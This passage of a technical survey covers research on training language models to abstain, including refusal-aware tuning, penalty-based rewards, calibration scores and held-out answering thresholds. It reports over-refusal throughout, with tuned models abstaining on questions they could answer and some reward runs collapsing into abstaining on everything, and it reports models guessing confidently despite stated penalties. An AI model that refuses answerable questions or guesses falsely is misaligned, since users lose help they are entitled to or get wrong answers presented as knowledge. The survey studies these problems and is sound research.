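They scored each tuned model out of 100 on a measure that rewards answering questions the untuned model got right and abstaining on those it got wrong. For Qwen3-8B, the filter raised the score from 75.0 to 76.2 on TriviaQA, the general-knowledge collection that supplied the training questions, and from 58.7 to 60.0 on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. The researchers' own method trained a probe on the model's hidden states and kept only the quarter of the questions that the probe placed furthest from the border between right and wrong. This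 method scored 77.6 on TriviaQA and 61.6 on Natural Questions. These gains of one to three points suggest that noisy labels do harm refusal-aware tuning but are not its main fault.

### The procedure reported for Llama 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a related procedure that Meta used on a production model. The developers took passages from the pretraining text, had Llama 3 write a factual question about each, and sampled several of its answers to each question. Llama 3 then compared each answer with the original passage and rated how informative it was. When the answers to a question were consistently informative but wrong, Llama 3 wrote a refusal, which the developers added to the fine-tuning data.

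Unlike R-Tuning, this method needs no human answer key, so a developer can produce large numbers of questions on any subject the text covers. It also samples several answers to each question, which filters out some of the lucky guesses and chance errors. Although the same model grades the answers, the check still counts as external validation because the model compares each answer with a passage instead of reporting on what it knows.

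However, the labels are only as accurate as the passages. The developers acknowledged that pretraining text contains contradictions and errors, and added a limited set of labeled examples on sensitive topics where false statements are common. The procedure may also teach a model to refuse questions about facts it has stored but can't recall directly. Every question is about something in the training text, and Calderon and colleagues found that models can often recall such facts after some intermediate reasoning.

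### Why tuned models abstain too often

Over-refusal is the most consistent side effect of this kind of training. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier experiment in which accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 45 to 29 percent after refusal-aware tuning. The paper traces the problem to two conflicts in the training data.

The first, which Zhu and colleagues call static conflict, arises when two similar questions get opposite labels. A model may give two answers nearly equal probability on both questions, and a tiny difference leads it to answer one correctly and the other incorrectly. Fine-tuning then trains it to answer the first and say "I don't know" to the second, although its hidden states for the two are almost the same. No general rule fits both examples, and the model may end up refusing both questions. Zhu and colleagues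 found many such pairs by comparing the hidden states of each question labeled "I don't know" with those of questions that kept their answers.

Dynamic conflict arises because fine-tuning changes which questions a model can answer. The developer labels all the questions before training, so a question may still have the target "I don't know" after the model has become able to answer it. To see how often this happens, Zhu and colleagues briefly trained Llama-3-8B on questions it already answered correctly and confidently, then tested it again on the rest. On MMLU, the probability the model gave the right option rose for 69 percent of the questions where it had been below one half.

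Going from 10 to 12 percent counts as a rise, so a rise does not mean the model now answers correctly. The effect was much smaller on open-ended questions. In a comparable run on TriviaQA, scores rose on only about 12 percent of the low-scoring questions. Practice with the exam format may explain part of the difference.

Their method, CRaFT, removes both kinds of example. It drops the questions the model got wrong but improved on during the brief training. From the rest, it keeps the right answers the model was most certain of, and relabels the wrong answers the model was least certain of as "I don't know". The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B. The researchers trained one set of models on MMLU and another on TriviaQA, and also tested the second set on Natural Questions. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

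| Test | Version | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Share of answers that were right |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MMLU | Untuned | 66.8% | 33.1% | 0% | 67% |
| MMLU | Standard tuning | 63.9% | 21.6% | 14.5% | 75% |
| MMLU | CRaFT | 53.3% | 9.6% | 37.1% | 85% |
| TriviaQA | Untuned | 66.8% | 33.2% | 0% | 67% |
| TriviaQA | Standard tuning | 45.4% | 13.2% | 41.4% | 77% |
| TriviaQA | CRaFT | 43.5% | 10.9% | 45.6% | 80% |
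| Natural Questions | Untuned | 40.3% | 59.7% | 0% | 40% |
| Natural Questions | Standard tuning | 17.2% | 25.6% | 57.2% | 40% |
| Natural Questions | CRaFT | 19.0% | 27.5% | 53.5% | 41% |

On MMLU, CRaFT cut wrong answers to 9.6 percent, from 21.6 percent with standard tuning. Right answers also fell, from 63.9 to 53.3 percent, although Zhu and colleagues present CRaFT as a remedy for over-refusal. Of the answers the model still gave, a larger share was right.

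The conflicts probably cause only part of the over-refusal. In all of these refusal-tuned versions, four out of five training examples ended in "I don't know", which would make almost any model more reluctant to answer. An and colleagues varied this mix while keeping the number of examples fixed. As the share of examples with a real answer rose, the tuned models gave more right answers and more wrong ones. They concluded that this kind of tuning cannot eliminate both over-refusal and hallucination.

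### Whether the habit carries over to new subjects

Zhang and colleagues called refusal a "meta-skill" that a model can learn on some tasks and use on others. The Natural Questions rows in the table above are evidence against this. After standard tuning on TriviaQA, Llama-3-8B abstained on 57 percent of the Natural Questions queries, but the answers it gave were right no more often than when it answered everything, so its choice of when to abstain was no better than chance. Some of what the older Llama-2-7B learned did carry over, since the share of its answers that were right rose from 29 to about 41 percent with CRaFT.

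An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, examined a larger change of subject between training and testing. They applied R-Tuning to Llama-3-8B using only ParaRel questions, then tested it on three other collections, including SciQ, a set of science exam questions. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from their published scores, assuming that the tuned model did not correctly answer any questions it had missed before tuning.

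| Test questions | Right before tuning | Right after tuning | Abstained, of those it had got right | Abstained, of those it had got wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ParaRel (training subjects) | 48.8% | 40.5% | about 14% | about 75% |
| TriviaQA | 68.4% | 26.3% | about 51% | about 73% |
| Natural Questions | 37.1% | 10.8% | about 56% | about 75% |
| SciQ | 65.3% | 14.6% | about 71% | about 81% |

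The tuned model abstained on roughly three quarters or more of the questions it used to get wrong in every collection. The training carried over poorly to questions it used to get right, where abstention rose from 14 percent on ParaRel to 71 percent on SciQ. The model had apparently learned to abstain on anything that didn't resemble the ParaRel questions it could answer. Qwen2.5-7B lost a similar share of its right answers. Reward-based training on the same ParaRel questions did much less damage, and Llama-3-8B still answered 52.4 percent of SciQ questions correctly.

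Broader training questions seem to help. An and colleagues applied R-Tuning to the same Llama model using general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA. On SciQ, the model scored 69.9 out of 100 for answering the questions it had previously got right, compared with 32.1 in An and Xu's experiment. The two teams graded answers differently, so the choice of questions may explain only part of that gap.

Even with the broader training, R-Tuning was sometimes no better than instructing an untuned model to abstain when uncertain. On Natural Questions, Llama-3-8B got a combined score of 58.7 with either method, while Qwen3-8B scored 59.8 with the instruction and 58.7 with R-Tuning. On SciQ, R-Tuning was far better for Llama, at 63.5 against 10.4, but only slightly better for Qwen. Developers should therefore compare a tuned model with an instructed one on the subjects their users will ask about, because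 improvement on the training subjects does not reliably predict improvement on others.

Whether a model abstains can also depend on the wording of the prompt. In an experiment reported in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the researchers left that instruction out of the test prompts, the model failed on every unanswerable question.

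*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier findings that further fine-tuning can also erode a model's ability to abstain. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that the order of training matters too. When researchers trained a model to refuse harmful requests and then to refuse questions it couldn't answer, it gave far fewer correct answers. Reversing the order preserved its accuracy, and it still learned both kinds of refusal. The researchers suggest that a model already trained to refuse harmful requests may start refusing everything when it is trained to refuse again. Most developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, so adding refusal-aware tuning afterwards could reduce the number of correct answers more than one would expect from experiments on knowledge questions alone.

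*DeclineCraft* (2026) found similar results for models that look up sources. Fine-tuning made them abstain more often when they should, but also made them attempt fewer of the questions they could have answered.

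## Scoring rules and rewards that penalise wrong answers

Refusal-aware tuning gives a model examples of when to abstain, but the examples don't specify how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. A scoring rule sets this difference by assigning points to each outcome. A developer can use the rule to grade finished models or as the reward in reinforcement learning.

### Why right-or-wrong grading favors guessing

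Kalai and colleagues prove that under the usual grading, with one point for a right answer and nothing for any other response, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. One of the possible answers must be right, so the test-taker must give at least one of them a probability above zero. The expected score for choosing that answer equals its probability of being right, which is higher than the zero earned by abstaining. The argument also applies to models that can search the web, because guessing still has a better expected score than abstaining when the search finds nothing useful.

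Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. The benchmarks included GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and SWE-bench, which tests how well models repair software. Nine of the ten graded responses as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, where a language model rates each response from 1 to 10. Its grading instructions suggest that "I don't know" may still get a lower rating than a fair response containing a hallucination.

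Researchers have also built special tests for hallucination. Kalai and colleagues argue that more of these tests will not help much, because a model taught to abstain will still fall in the main rankings. They want to change how the main benchmarks are scored.

### The confidence at which answering pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

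p − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero, and so better than abstaining, when

p > L / (1 + L)

With a penalty of 3, the break-even confidence is 3/4. A model with a confidence of 0.8 should answer, because answering has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At 0.7 it should abstain, because the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points. With no penalty, as in right-or-wrong grading, the break-even confidence is zero.

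A developer can also choose a target confidence t and calculate the penalty as t / (1 − t). The penalty is 1 for a target of 50 percent and 9 for a target of 90 percent. The first version of Kalai and colleagues' paper prints a penalty of 2 for a target of 75 percent, but the formula gives 3.

Some human exams, including India's entrance exam for engineering colleges and earlier versions of the American SAT, have penalised wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the confidence target and the penalty in the instructions for each question. If the penalty isn't stated, a model that answers more often can score better when the penalty is low, and one that abstains more often can score better when it is high, but neither can adjust to the penalty in use. If the penalty is stated, a single model could do best at every target. Ideally the penalty would reflect the harm a wrong answer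 does, but Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical for a general test because the harm varies so much between uses.

### Checking confidence through behavior

Kalai and colleagues call a model behaviorally calibrated if, at every target, it answers when its chance of being right is above the target and abstains when it is below. An auditor can check this without asking the model for a percentage, by giving it the same questions under several targets and counting the right and wrong answers.

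Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions when the target is 50 percent, and gets 66 right. When the target rises to 75 percent, it answers only 60 of those questions and gets 54 right. It had answered 12 of the 20 dropped questions correctly, or 60 percent. This fits behavioral calibration, since the model's chance of being right on those questions should lie between 50 and 75 percent. If it had kept answering all 80, or had dropped questions it nearly always gets right, the auditor could conclude it wasn't following the target.

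*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) reports a test of this kind on 11 leading models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The prompts allowed "I don't know", stated the points for each outcome and told the model to maximize its expected score. The penalty for a wrong answer was 1, 5, 25 or 100 points, and a control prompt mentioned no penalty.

The models hardly reacted. On MedQA, a set of 1,273 medical exam questions, no model abstained under any of the five prompts, in about 70,000 answers. Between 6 and 36 percent of the answers were wrong. At a penalty of 100 points per wrong answer, a model with 94 right answers and 6 wrong ones would score −506, while abstaining every time would score 0.

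Some models did respond to the penalty on GPQA, where they made more mistakes. GPT-4o abstained on 5 percent of the questions without a stated penalty and on 21 percent at a penalty of 100. That is still far too few, because at that penalty answering has a better expected score than abstaining only when confidence is above 99 percent.

Recognizing the risk did not always stop a model from answering. On a salary problem with a penalty of 5, DeepSeek-V3 wrote that the wording was ambiguous and that "I don't know" was the safest response, then gave a wrong figure. Stating the penalty had little effect on these models, which is a reason to build it into training, though newer models may follow stated penalties better.

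### Training with a penalty

Most of the experiments below use GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model produces several responses, often eight, to the same question. A program scores each response against a reference answer. Training then makes responses that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

Mohamadi and colleagues used a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and minus the penalty for a wrong answer, and called the method Reinforced Hesitation. They first tested it on logic puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. Trained without a penalty, a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, solved about 84 percent of the puzzles and got most of the rest wrong. A copy trained with a penalty of 1 solved 77.5 percent, abstained on 19.5 percent and got 3 percent wrong.

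They also trained five copies of a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on the two hardest levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems. The table shows the results on 2,538 other problems. They also used these problems to choose which stage of training to report, so the figures may be slightly too favourable.

| Penalty | Break-even confidence | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Share of answers that were right |
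|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 95.8% |

Per 100 problems, a penalty of 1 removed about 5 wrong answers and less than 1 right one. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 removed 19 right answers and only 2 or 3 wrong ones. This is close to what the break-even formula predicts, although it looks like over-refusal. Under the formula, the higher penalty should make the model drop exactly those problems on which its chance of being right is between 83 and 91 percent, and about 88 percent of the extra abstentions replaced right answers. The step from 1 to 2 fits the formula less well, since about 90 percent of the answers lost there were right. These are net differences between separately trained copies,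 so they are only a rough check.

Some of the penalties also fell on right answers, because between 10 and 21 percent of the answers marked wrong differed from the reference only in notation.

On medical questions, which depend more on stored facts, the model had to leave many more questions unanswered to become more accurate. Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. Without a penalty, it answered almost every question and was right half the time. With a penalty of 5, it answered 7 percent of new questions and got 87 percent of those right. Results were similar on MedQA, which has much longer questions and wasn't used in training. Raising the penalty can't turn a weak model into a useful cautious one. With a penalty of 10, the model abstained on more than 99 percent of the questions, which was sensible given the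 reward, because the break-even accuracy is then 91 percent and none of the medical models was that accurate even on the questions it chose to answer.

Mohamadi and colleagues also tried to train one model to adjust to whatever penalty the prompt stated. On MATH, its abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points across the separately trained copies. A single model that performs best at every target, as Kalai and colleagues envisaged, would have to change its abstention rate much more.

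The separate copies can answer in sequence, starting with the most cautious, with each passing on the problems it abstains on. On MATH, the four copies trained with a penalty together got 88.5 percent right and 6.9 percent wrong. Adding the copy trained without a penalty raised these figures to 90.0 and 10.0 percent. Asking a single copy repeatedly has a similar effect. When the researchers put each logic puzzle to the penalty-1 copy up to 64 times, stopping at its first answer, right answers rose from 77.5 to 92.5 percent and wrong ones from 3 to 7 percent. A user who keeps retrying after an abstention can therefore undo some of the caution gained from training.

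### When training ends in constant abstention

On the logic puzzles, the model trained with a penalty of 20 always abstained, although answering some of the puzzles would have scored better. The copy trained with a penalty of 10 answered about two thirds of them and got more than 99 percent of its answers right, well above the 95 percent accuracy at which answering starts to score better than abstaining under a penalty of 20.

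Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, studied the same kind of collapse with a penalty of 1 and traced it to the start of training. Suppose a model gives eight responses to a hard question, of which six are wrong and two are abstentions. The average score is −0.75, so the abstentions, at 0, are above average and become more probable. Gao and colleagues found that groups with abstentions and wrong answers only were more common early in training than groups in which abstentions competed with right answers. The model therefore learned to abstain before it had learned to answer better. Once all eight responses are abstentions, they have the same score, and the model stops learning. In one run the model reached 100 percent abstention and stayed there.

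KARL, their remedy, makes the reward depend on the whole group of responses. If at least one response is right, right answers earn 1 point and both errors and abstentions lose 1. If none is right, abstentions earn 1 point and errors lose 1. In the first of two training stages, half of the questions use ordinary right-or-wrong scoring, so that the model gets better at answering without being pushed towards abstaining. The second stage applies the new reward to every question. When the researchers used right-or-wrong scoring for all the questions in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining and never started again, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only responses that the model sometimes produces.

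The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, from which the training questions also came.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Instruction to abstain, no training | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| R-Tuning | 24.8% | 18.4% | 56.8% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% |
| Reward of +1, 0 and −1 | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |

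The model trained with KARL gave about 8 more right answers per 100 questions than the one trained with the fixed reward, and about 5 more wrong ones. If a right answer earns 1 point, KARL's model scores higher only when the penalty for a wrong answer is below about 1.5 points. At a penalty of 3, the fixed reward's model would score about 0 and KARL's about −7. Gao and colleagues rank KARL first on a reliability score that combines accuracy and errors differently, so their ranking is a poor guide for a developer who wants to penalise errors heavily.

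KARL also counts a question as answerable if just one response in the group is right, and every abstention in the group then loses a point. If a model gets a question right one time in eight, a group of eight responses has about a two-in-three chance of including a right answer. The reward would thus often discourage abstention on questions where the model is mostly guessing, which is hard to reconcile with the knowledge norm.

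Reward training carried over to new subjects better than R-Tuning, as An and Xu also found. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the R-Tuned Llama abstained on 88 percent of the questions and got only 10 percent right. The model trained with the fixed reward got 72 percent right, and the KARL model got 80 percent, close to the untrained model's 82.

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also uses the group of responses to judge how hard a question is for the model. It calculates s, the share of attempted answers that are right. After the usual comparison with the group's average, it adds 1 − 2s to the result for each abstention. This adds 1 if every attempt failed and subtracts 1 if every attempt succeeded. The break-even point stays at 50 percent, but the push towards or away from abstaining grows as the model's success rate moves further from that point. The method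 adjusts the result after the comparison because changing the reward itself would shift the group's average and weaken the signal from rare right answers.

TIAR beat the fixed reward on 17 of 31 sets of test questions, by a measure that counts both missed and needless abstentions. That is about what chance would give, and Pan and colleagues trained each model only once, so the experiment doesn't establish an advantage.

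### Points for abstaining

A developer can also keep the penalty at 1 and vary the points for abstaining, as Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) did in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*. If abstaining earns r points, answering has the higher expected score when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + r)/2. Jha and colleagues trained two small models, Granite with 2 billion parameters and Qwen with 4 billion, on MedMCQA.

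| Points for abstaining | Break-even confidence | Granite: right | Granite: abstained | Qwen: right | Qwen: abstained |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% | 0% | 60.6% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% | 7% | 60.0% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0% | 78% | 55.7% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% | 100% | 48.0% | 41% |

When the reward for abstaining is −0.5, a random guess among four options scores just as well on average, and neither model abstained. Increasing the reward from −0.25 to 0 raised Granite's abstention rate from 7 to 78 percent and Qwen's from 6.5 to 16 percent. The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but Granite's increase is far too large to be noise. A reward that works for one model may therefore make another abstain on most questions.

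Granite had the opposite problem on open-ended mathematics. Before training, it almost never said "I don't know", so it produced no abstentions for the reward to strengthen, and it still never abstained afterwards. Jha and colleagues then fine-tuned it on examples in which a random 30 percent of the answers were "I don't know", before applying reinforcement learning. The resulting model got 35 percent right and 26 percent wrong, and abstained on 39 percent. Starting from R-Tuning, which assigns "I don't know" to questions the model actually got wrong, gave a worse result, with 21 percent right and 34 percent wrong. The researchers attribute this to the number of such examples, since the R-Tuned model was already saying "I don't know" about 60 percent of the time when reinforcement learning began. As preparation for reinforcement learning, the number of abstentions in the examples apparently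 mattered more than whether they were assigned to questions the model got wrong.

### Questions that have no answer

A model may also need to abstain because the question is defective. For example, a problem may define x and ask for x² + y without giving any information about y. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained a model with 3 billion parameters to abstain on such questions and explain what was missing. On an unanswerable question, the model earned 0.3 points for "I don't know" and another 0.7 if a second model judged that its explanation matched a reference explanation. On an answerable question, it earned 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lost 1 for abstaining.

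Together with an initial round of fine-tuning, this raised abstention on unanswerable questions from 9.4 to 68.1 percent, and the model also gave a correct explanation on 55.1 percent of them. Needless abstention on answerable questions rose only from 18.8 to 20.4 percent. In a version without a penalty for needless abstention, that rate reached 36.2 percent and accuracy on answerable questions fell from 57.2 to 46.1 percent, so over-refusal needs its own penalty here.

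Unlike the rewards above, this one teaches the model to notice faults in questions, which any careful reader could find. It also encourages the model to guess when it doesn't know the answer to a sound question, because a wrong guess loses no points and an abstention loses one.

Learned refusals may also depend on an explicit instruction in the prompt. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, they vanished when the test prompts no longer included the instruction to say "I don't know". The researchers advise developers to keep the instruction in the system prompt, the standing text a model receives before each conversation.

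Their main experiments had better results, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for an error. On TriviaQA, Qwen3-4B's wrong answers fell from 66 to 29 percent, and its right answers rose from 34 to 45 percent. Another model, MiMo-7B, made far fewer errors after the first 40 steps of training, but most of its gain in accuracy came later.

In longer answers, models also avoided errors by saying less. On FactScore, a test that checks each claim in a long answer separately, the share of Qwen3-4B's claims that were correct rose from 29 to 76 percent, but the average number of claims per answer fell from about 17 to 8. When the researchers added points for making more claims, the answers grew longer and less accurate. A model can leave doubtful details out of a long answer without saying "I don't know", so counting abstentions would miss this loss of coverage.

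### Rewarding an accurate percentage

A reward can also teach a model to hedge with a percentage. For this it needs a proper scoring rule, which is a rule that gives the best expected score to someone who reports their actual estimate. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome. If q is the stated confidence and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

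c − (q − c)²

A model that gives an answer with 80 percent confidence scores 1 − 0.2² = 0.96 if the answer is right and 0 − 0.8² = −0.64 if it is wrong.

If a model has a 70 percent chance of being right and states 70 percent, the squared difference between its stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) is 0.09 when it is right and 0.49 when it is wrong. The average is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If it states 90 percent, the average is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, and stating 50 percent also gives 0.25. In general, if p is the real chance and q is the stated one, the average is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest when q equals p.

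The first term of the reward, c, prevents a model from getting a perfect score by giving an absurd answer and stating 0 percent confidence. A model that states its confidence accurately earns p² on average, so it does best to give the answer most likely to be right.

When a model states its confidence as a percentage, a developer can choose the penalty after training and have the system abstain whenever the percentage is below the break-even point. Mohamadi and colleagues compared this method on MATH with their own, which uses a copy of the model trained on the chosen penalty. At a penalty of 1, the results were close: the trained copy got 87.6 percent right and 6.3 percent wrong, and the stated-confidence model got 87.3 percent right and 7.4 percent wrong. At a penalty of 10, the error rates were again similar, at 2.8 percent for the trained copy and 2.6 percent for the stated-confidence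 model, but the trained copy got 62.9 percent right and the stated-confidence model only 42.7 percent.

The second model gave many of its right answers a confidence below the 91 percent that this penalty requires. Its percentages were also coarse. Moving the cutoff from 67 to 83 percent changed almost nothing, so the model must rarely have stated a figure in between. However, the same model worked for every penalty, while the other method needed a separate copy for each. A user who sees the percentage can also decide how much risk to accept.

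### What a reward can teach

The reward for a response depends only on whether the model abstained or matched the reference answer, and on any confidence it stated. Training therefore strengthens the model's reliance on any cue that correlates with whether its answers to the training questions are right. A cue may be private information in the model's hidden states, but an unfamiliar name or a difficult subject could also serve as one.

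In the logic puzzles, for example, the prompt told the model to say "I don't know" if it could not reach an answer within about 4,000 tokens (short pieces of text). A response that ran past the limit lost half as many points as a wrong answer. Before training, about 90 percent of the responses to hard puzzles ran past the limit, compared with 25 percent for easy ones. After training with a penalty, the model abstained on most of the hard puzzles and few of the easy ones. It may have learned partly to stop when the work was getting long. In 59 percent of the 44 abstentions that Mohamadi and colleagues examined, the model gave a reason such as "This is taking too long."

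The reasons were similar whether the abstention avoided an error or gave up a puzzle that a copy that abstained less usually solved. On one puzzle, the copy trained without a penalty was right every time, while the penalty-10 copy abstained in 72 percent of its attempts. The penalty-10 copy was still very reliable when it did answer. It had learned a policy that fitted the outside labels, and such a policy can work well even if the model cannot tell whether its own answers are correct.

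A policy of this kind can fail on questions that lack the cues it relies on. Fine-tuning did little to make Cheang and colleagues' model refuse new questions that it got wrong because of a strong false association. Reward training probably has the same weakness, because learning from points instead of examples gives the model no new information about the next question.

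## Setting an answering threshold on held-out questions

A developer can also make a system abstain without retraining the model. In selective answering, the system shows a draft answer to the user only if the draft's score reaches a threshold. To choose the threshold, the developer runs the model on held-out questions and measures how often drafts with different scores are right.

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow, who in 1970 derived rules for when a classifier should reject a case instead of labelling it, given the penalties for errors and rejections. When the classifier's probabilities are accurate, such a rule is a cutoff like the break-even confidence in the previous section. A language model's confidence is often inaccurate, so a cutoff of 75 percent may let through answers that are right only half the time. Testing the cutoff on held-out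 questions shows how often the answers it lets through are right.

### Risk and coverage at different thresholds

Suppose a developer has 1,000 held-out questions, and the model drafts correct answers for 750 of them. The table shows what might happen at five thresholds.

| Minimum score | Answered | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk | 95% upper bound on the risk |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
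| none | 1,000 | 250 | 100% | 25% | 27.4% |
| 0.5 | 800 | 80 | 80% | 10% | 11.9% |
| 0.8 | 600 | 18 | 60% | 3% | 4.4% |
| 0.9 | 300 | 6 | 30% | 2% | 3.9% |
| 0.95 | 100 | 3 | 10% | 3% | 7.6% |

Plotting selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold gives a risk–coverage curve. With a good score, the risk drops quickly as the system withholds its least certain answers. But the risk can rise again as the threshold gets stricter. In the table, it rises from 2 to 3 percent at the strictest threshold, because 3 of the 100 highest-scoring answers are wrong.

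A model trained to abstain has one coverage and one risk, so it is a single point on this graph. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) therefore compares training a model to abstain with thresholding an ordinary model's confidence at the same coverage. For example, LLaMA-13B answered 44 percent of ParaRel questions after R-Tuning taught it to abstain. The fair comparison is with the 44 percent of answers in which an ordinary model is most confident, not with all of that model's answers.

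### Where the score comes from

The score that requires the least computation is the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer. This works fairly well for short answers, but a long answer gets a low probability just because it contains many words, each of which could have been different.

Agreement between samples avoids this problem. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) took an answer from Google's Gemini Pro, sampled ten more answers to the same question, and asked the model how many of the ten meant the same as the first. They tested this on puzzles that often led to long answers, about when a person could have visited a place given the rest of her day. They set the threshold so that the system would answer wrongly on at most 10 percent of all questions. The system abstained on 12 percent of the puzzles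 when it used agreement and 22 percent when it used answer probabilities, and it answered about 8 percent wrongly in both cases. On trivia questions with short answers, the two scores did about equally well. The researchers acknowledge that agreement can't reveal an error that the model repeats every time.

The score can also come from a separate predictor. Xiao and colleagues found that models have little or no advantage in predicting their own correctness, so they fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the graded MMLU answers of eight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They called the result a Generalized Correctness Model. Its input is the question, the name of the model that answered, and the answer itself. The score is the probability it gives to "yes, this is right".

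For Llama3-70B's answers, the predictor had an AUROC of 0.849, while Llama3-70B's own confidence had an AUROC of 0.584, little better than chance. At a selective risk of 5 percent, the predictor's scores allowed 30.0 percentage points more coverage than Llama3-70B's own confidence, and 10.8 points more than a predictor trained on a single model's record. These figures come from risk–coverage curves for the test questions, so they show which score is better but don't guarantee a selective risk of 5 percent on new questions.

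The predictor also worked on models that had no part in its training. It judged the answers of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, better than a predictor trained on that model's own record (AUROC 0.876 compared with 0.853). It transferred less well to new questions. On TriviaQA it ranked answers as well as a predictor trained on TriviaQA, but its percentages were off by 10.5 points on average, compared with 2.3 points for the other predictor. A threshold set on the exam questions could therefore have been in the wrong place for TriviaQA. When Xiao and colleagues adjusted the percentages using 5 percent of the TriviaQA data, the average error fell to 3.1 points.

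### What 1,000 held-out questions can establish

At the threshold in the table that lets 600 answers through, 18 of those answers are wrong, so the selective risk is 18/600, or 3 percent. Another 1,000 questions from the same source might have produced 12 errors or 25, so the developer needs an upper bound on the risk that allows for chance variation between samples.

A standard choice is the Clopper–Pearson bound. The developer looks for the error rate R at which 18 or fewer errors in 600 answers would happen just 5 percent of the time:

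P(X ≤ 18) = 0.05

where X is the number of errors in 600 answers that each have probability R of being wrong. The solution is R = 4.4 percent. If the true rate were higher than that, a result this good would be rarer still. A developer who always computes the bound this way will find the true rate at or below it for at least 95 percent of the sets of held-out questions she might draw.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, Dong and Shinnou (2026) also consider a simpler formula, Hoeffding's bound. Here it gives 0.03 + √(ln 20 / 1,200), or 8.0 percent, which is valid but much looser.

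The 4.4 percent bound holds only if the developer chose the threshold before seeing the results. If she tries 20 thresholds and keeps the most lenient one that looks safe, she has had 20 chances to be misled by luck. To correct for this, Dong and Shinnou divide the permitted 5 percent chance of failure by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, each bound may fail only 0.25 percent of the time, and the bound for 18 errors in 600 answers rises to 5.5 percent. The threshold then misses a 5 percent target that it would have met if she had fixed it in advance. With 100 thresholds, the bound rises to 6.0 percent.

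She can avoid the correction by deciding beforehand to test the thresholds from strict to lenient and stop at the first whose bound exceeds the target. The bounds in the table, starting from the threshold with 300 answers, are 3.9, 4.4 and 11.9 percent, so she stops at the third threshold and uses the second, which has 600 answers. This is safe because she can end up with a threshold that is too risky only if the first such threshold in her order passes by luck, and the chance of that is at most 5 percent. *COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) uses a stopping rule of this kind.

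The search has to begin at a threshold that lets enough answers through. In the table, a search that began with the strictest threshold would have ended there, because 3 errors in 100 answers give an upper bound of 7.6 percent on the error rate. Even with no errors, certifying an error rate of at most 5 percent takes 59 answers, and certifying at most 1 percent takes 299.

### Using a score that is badly calibrated

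These calculations use the score only to rank the drafts, not as a percentage. The graded answers show how many errors lie above each threshold. Suppose a model assigns 99 percent confidence to half of its answers and 90 percent to the other half. On the held-out questions, 96 percent of the first group and 60 percent of the second are right. The model is overconfident in both groups, but a threshold of 99 percent still gives 50 percent coverage, with only 4 percent of the given answers wrong.

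A useless score mainly reduces coverage. If the scores are unrelated to correctness and the model gets a quarter of the questions wrong, about a quarter of its answers will be wrong at any threshold. Hardly any set of held-out questions will then yield a threshold certified at a 5 percent error rate, so the system will almost always abstain on everything.

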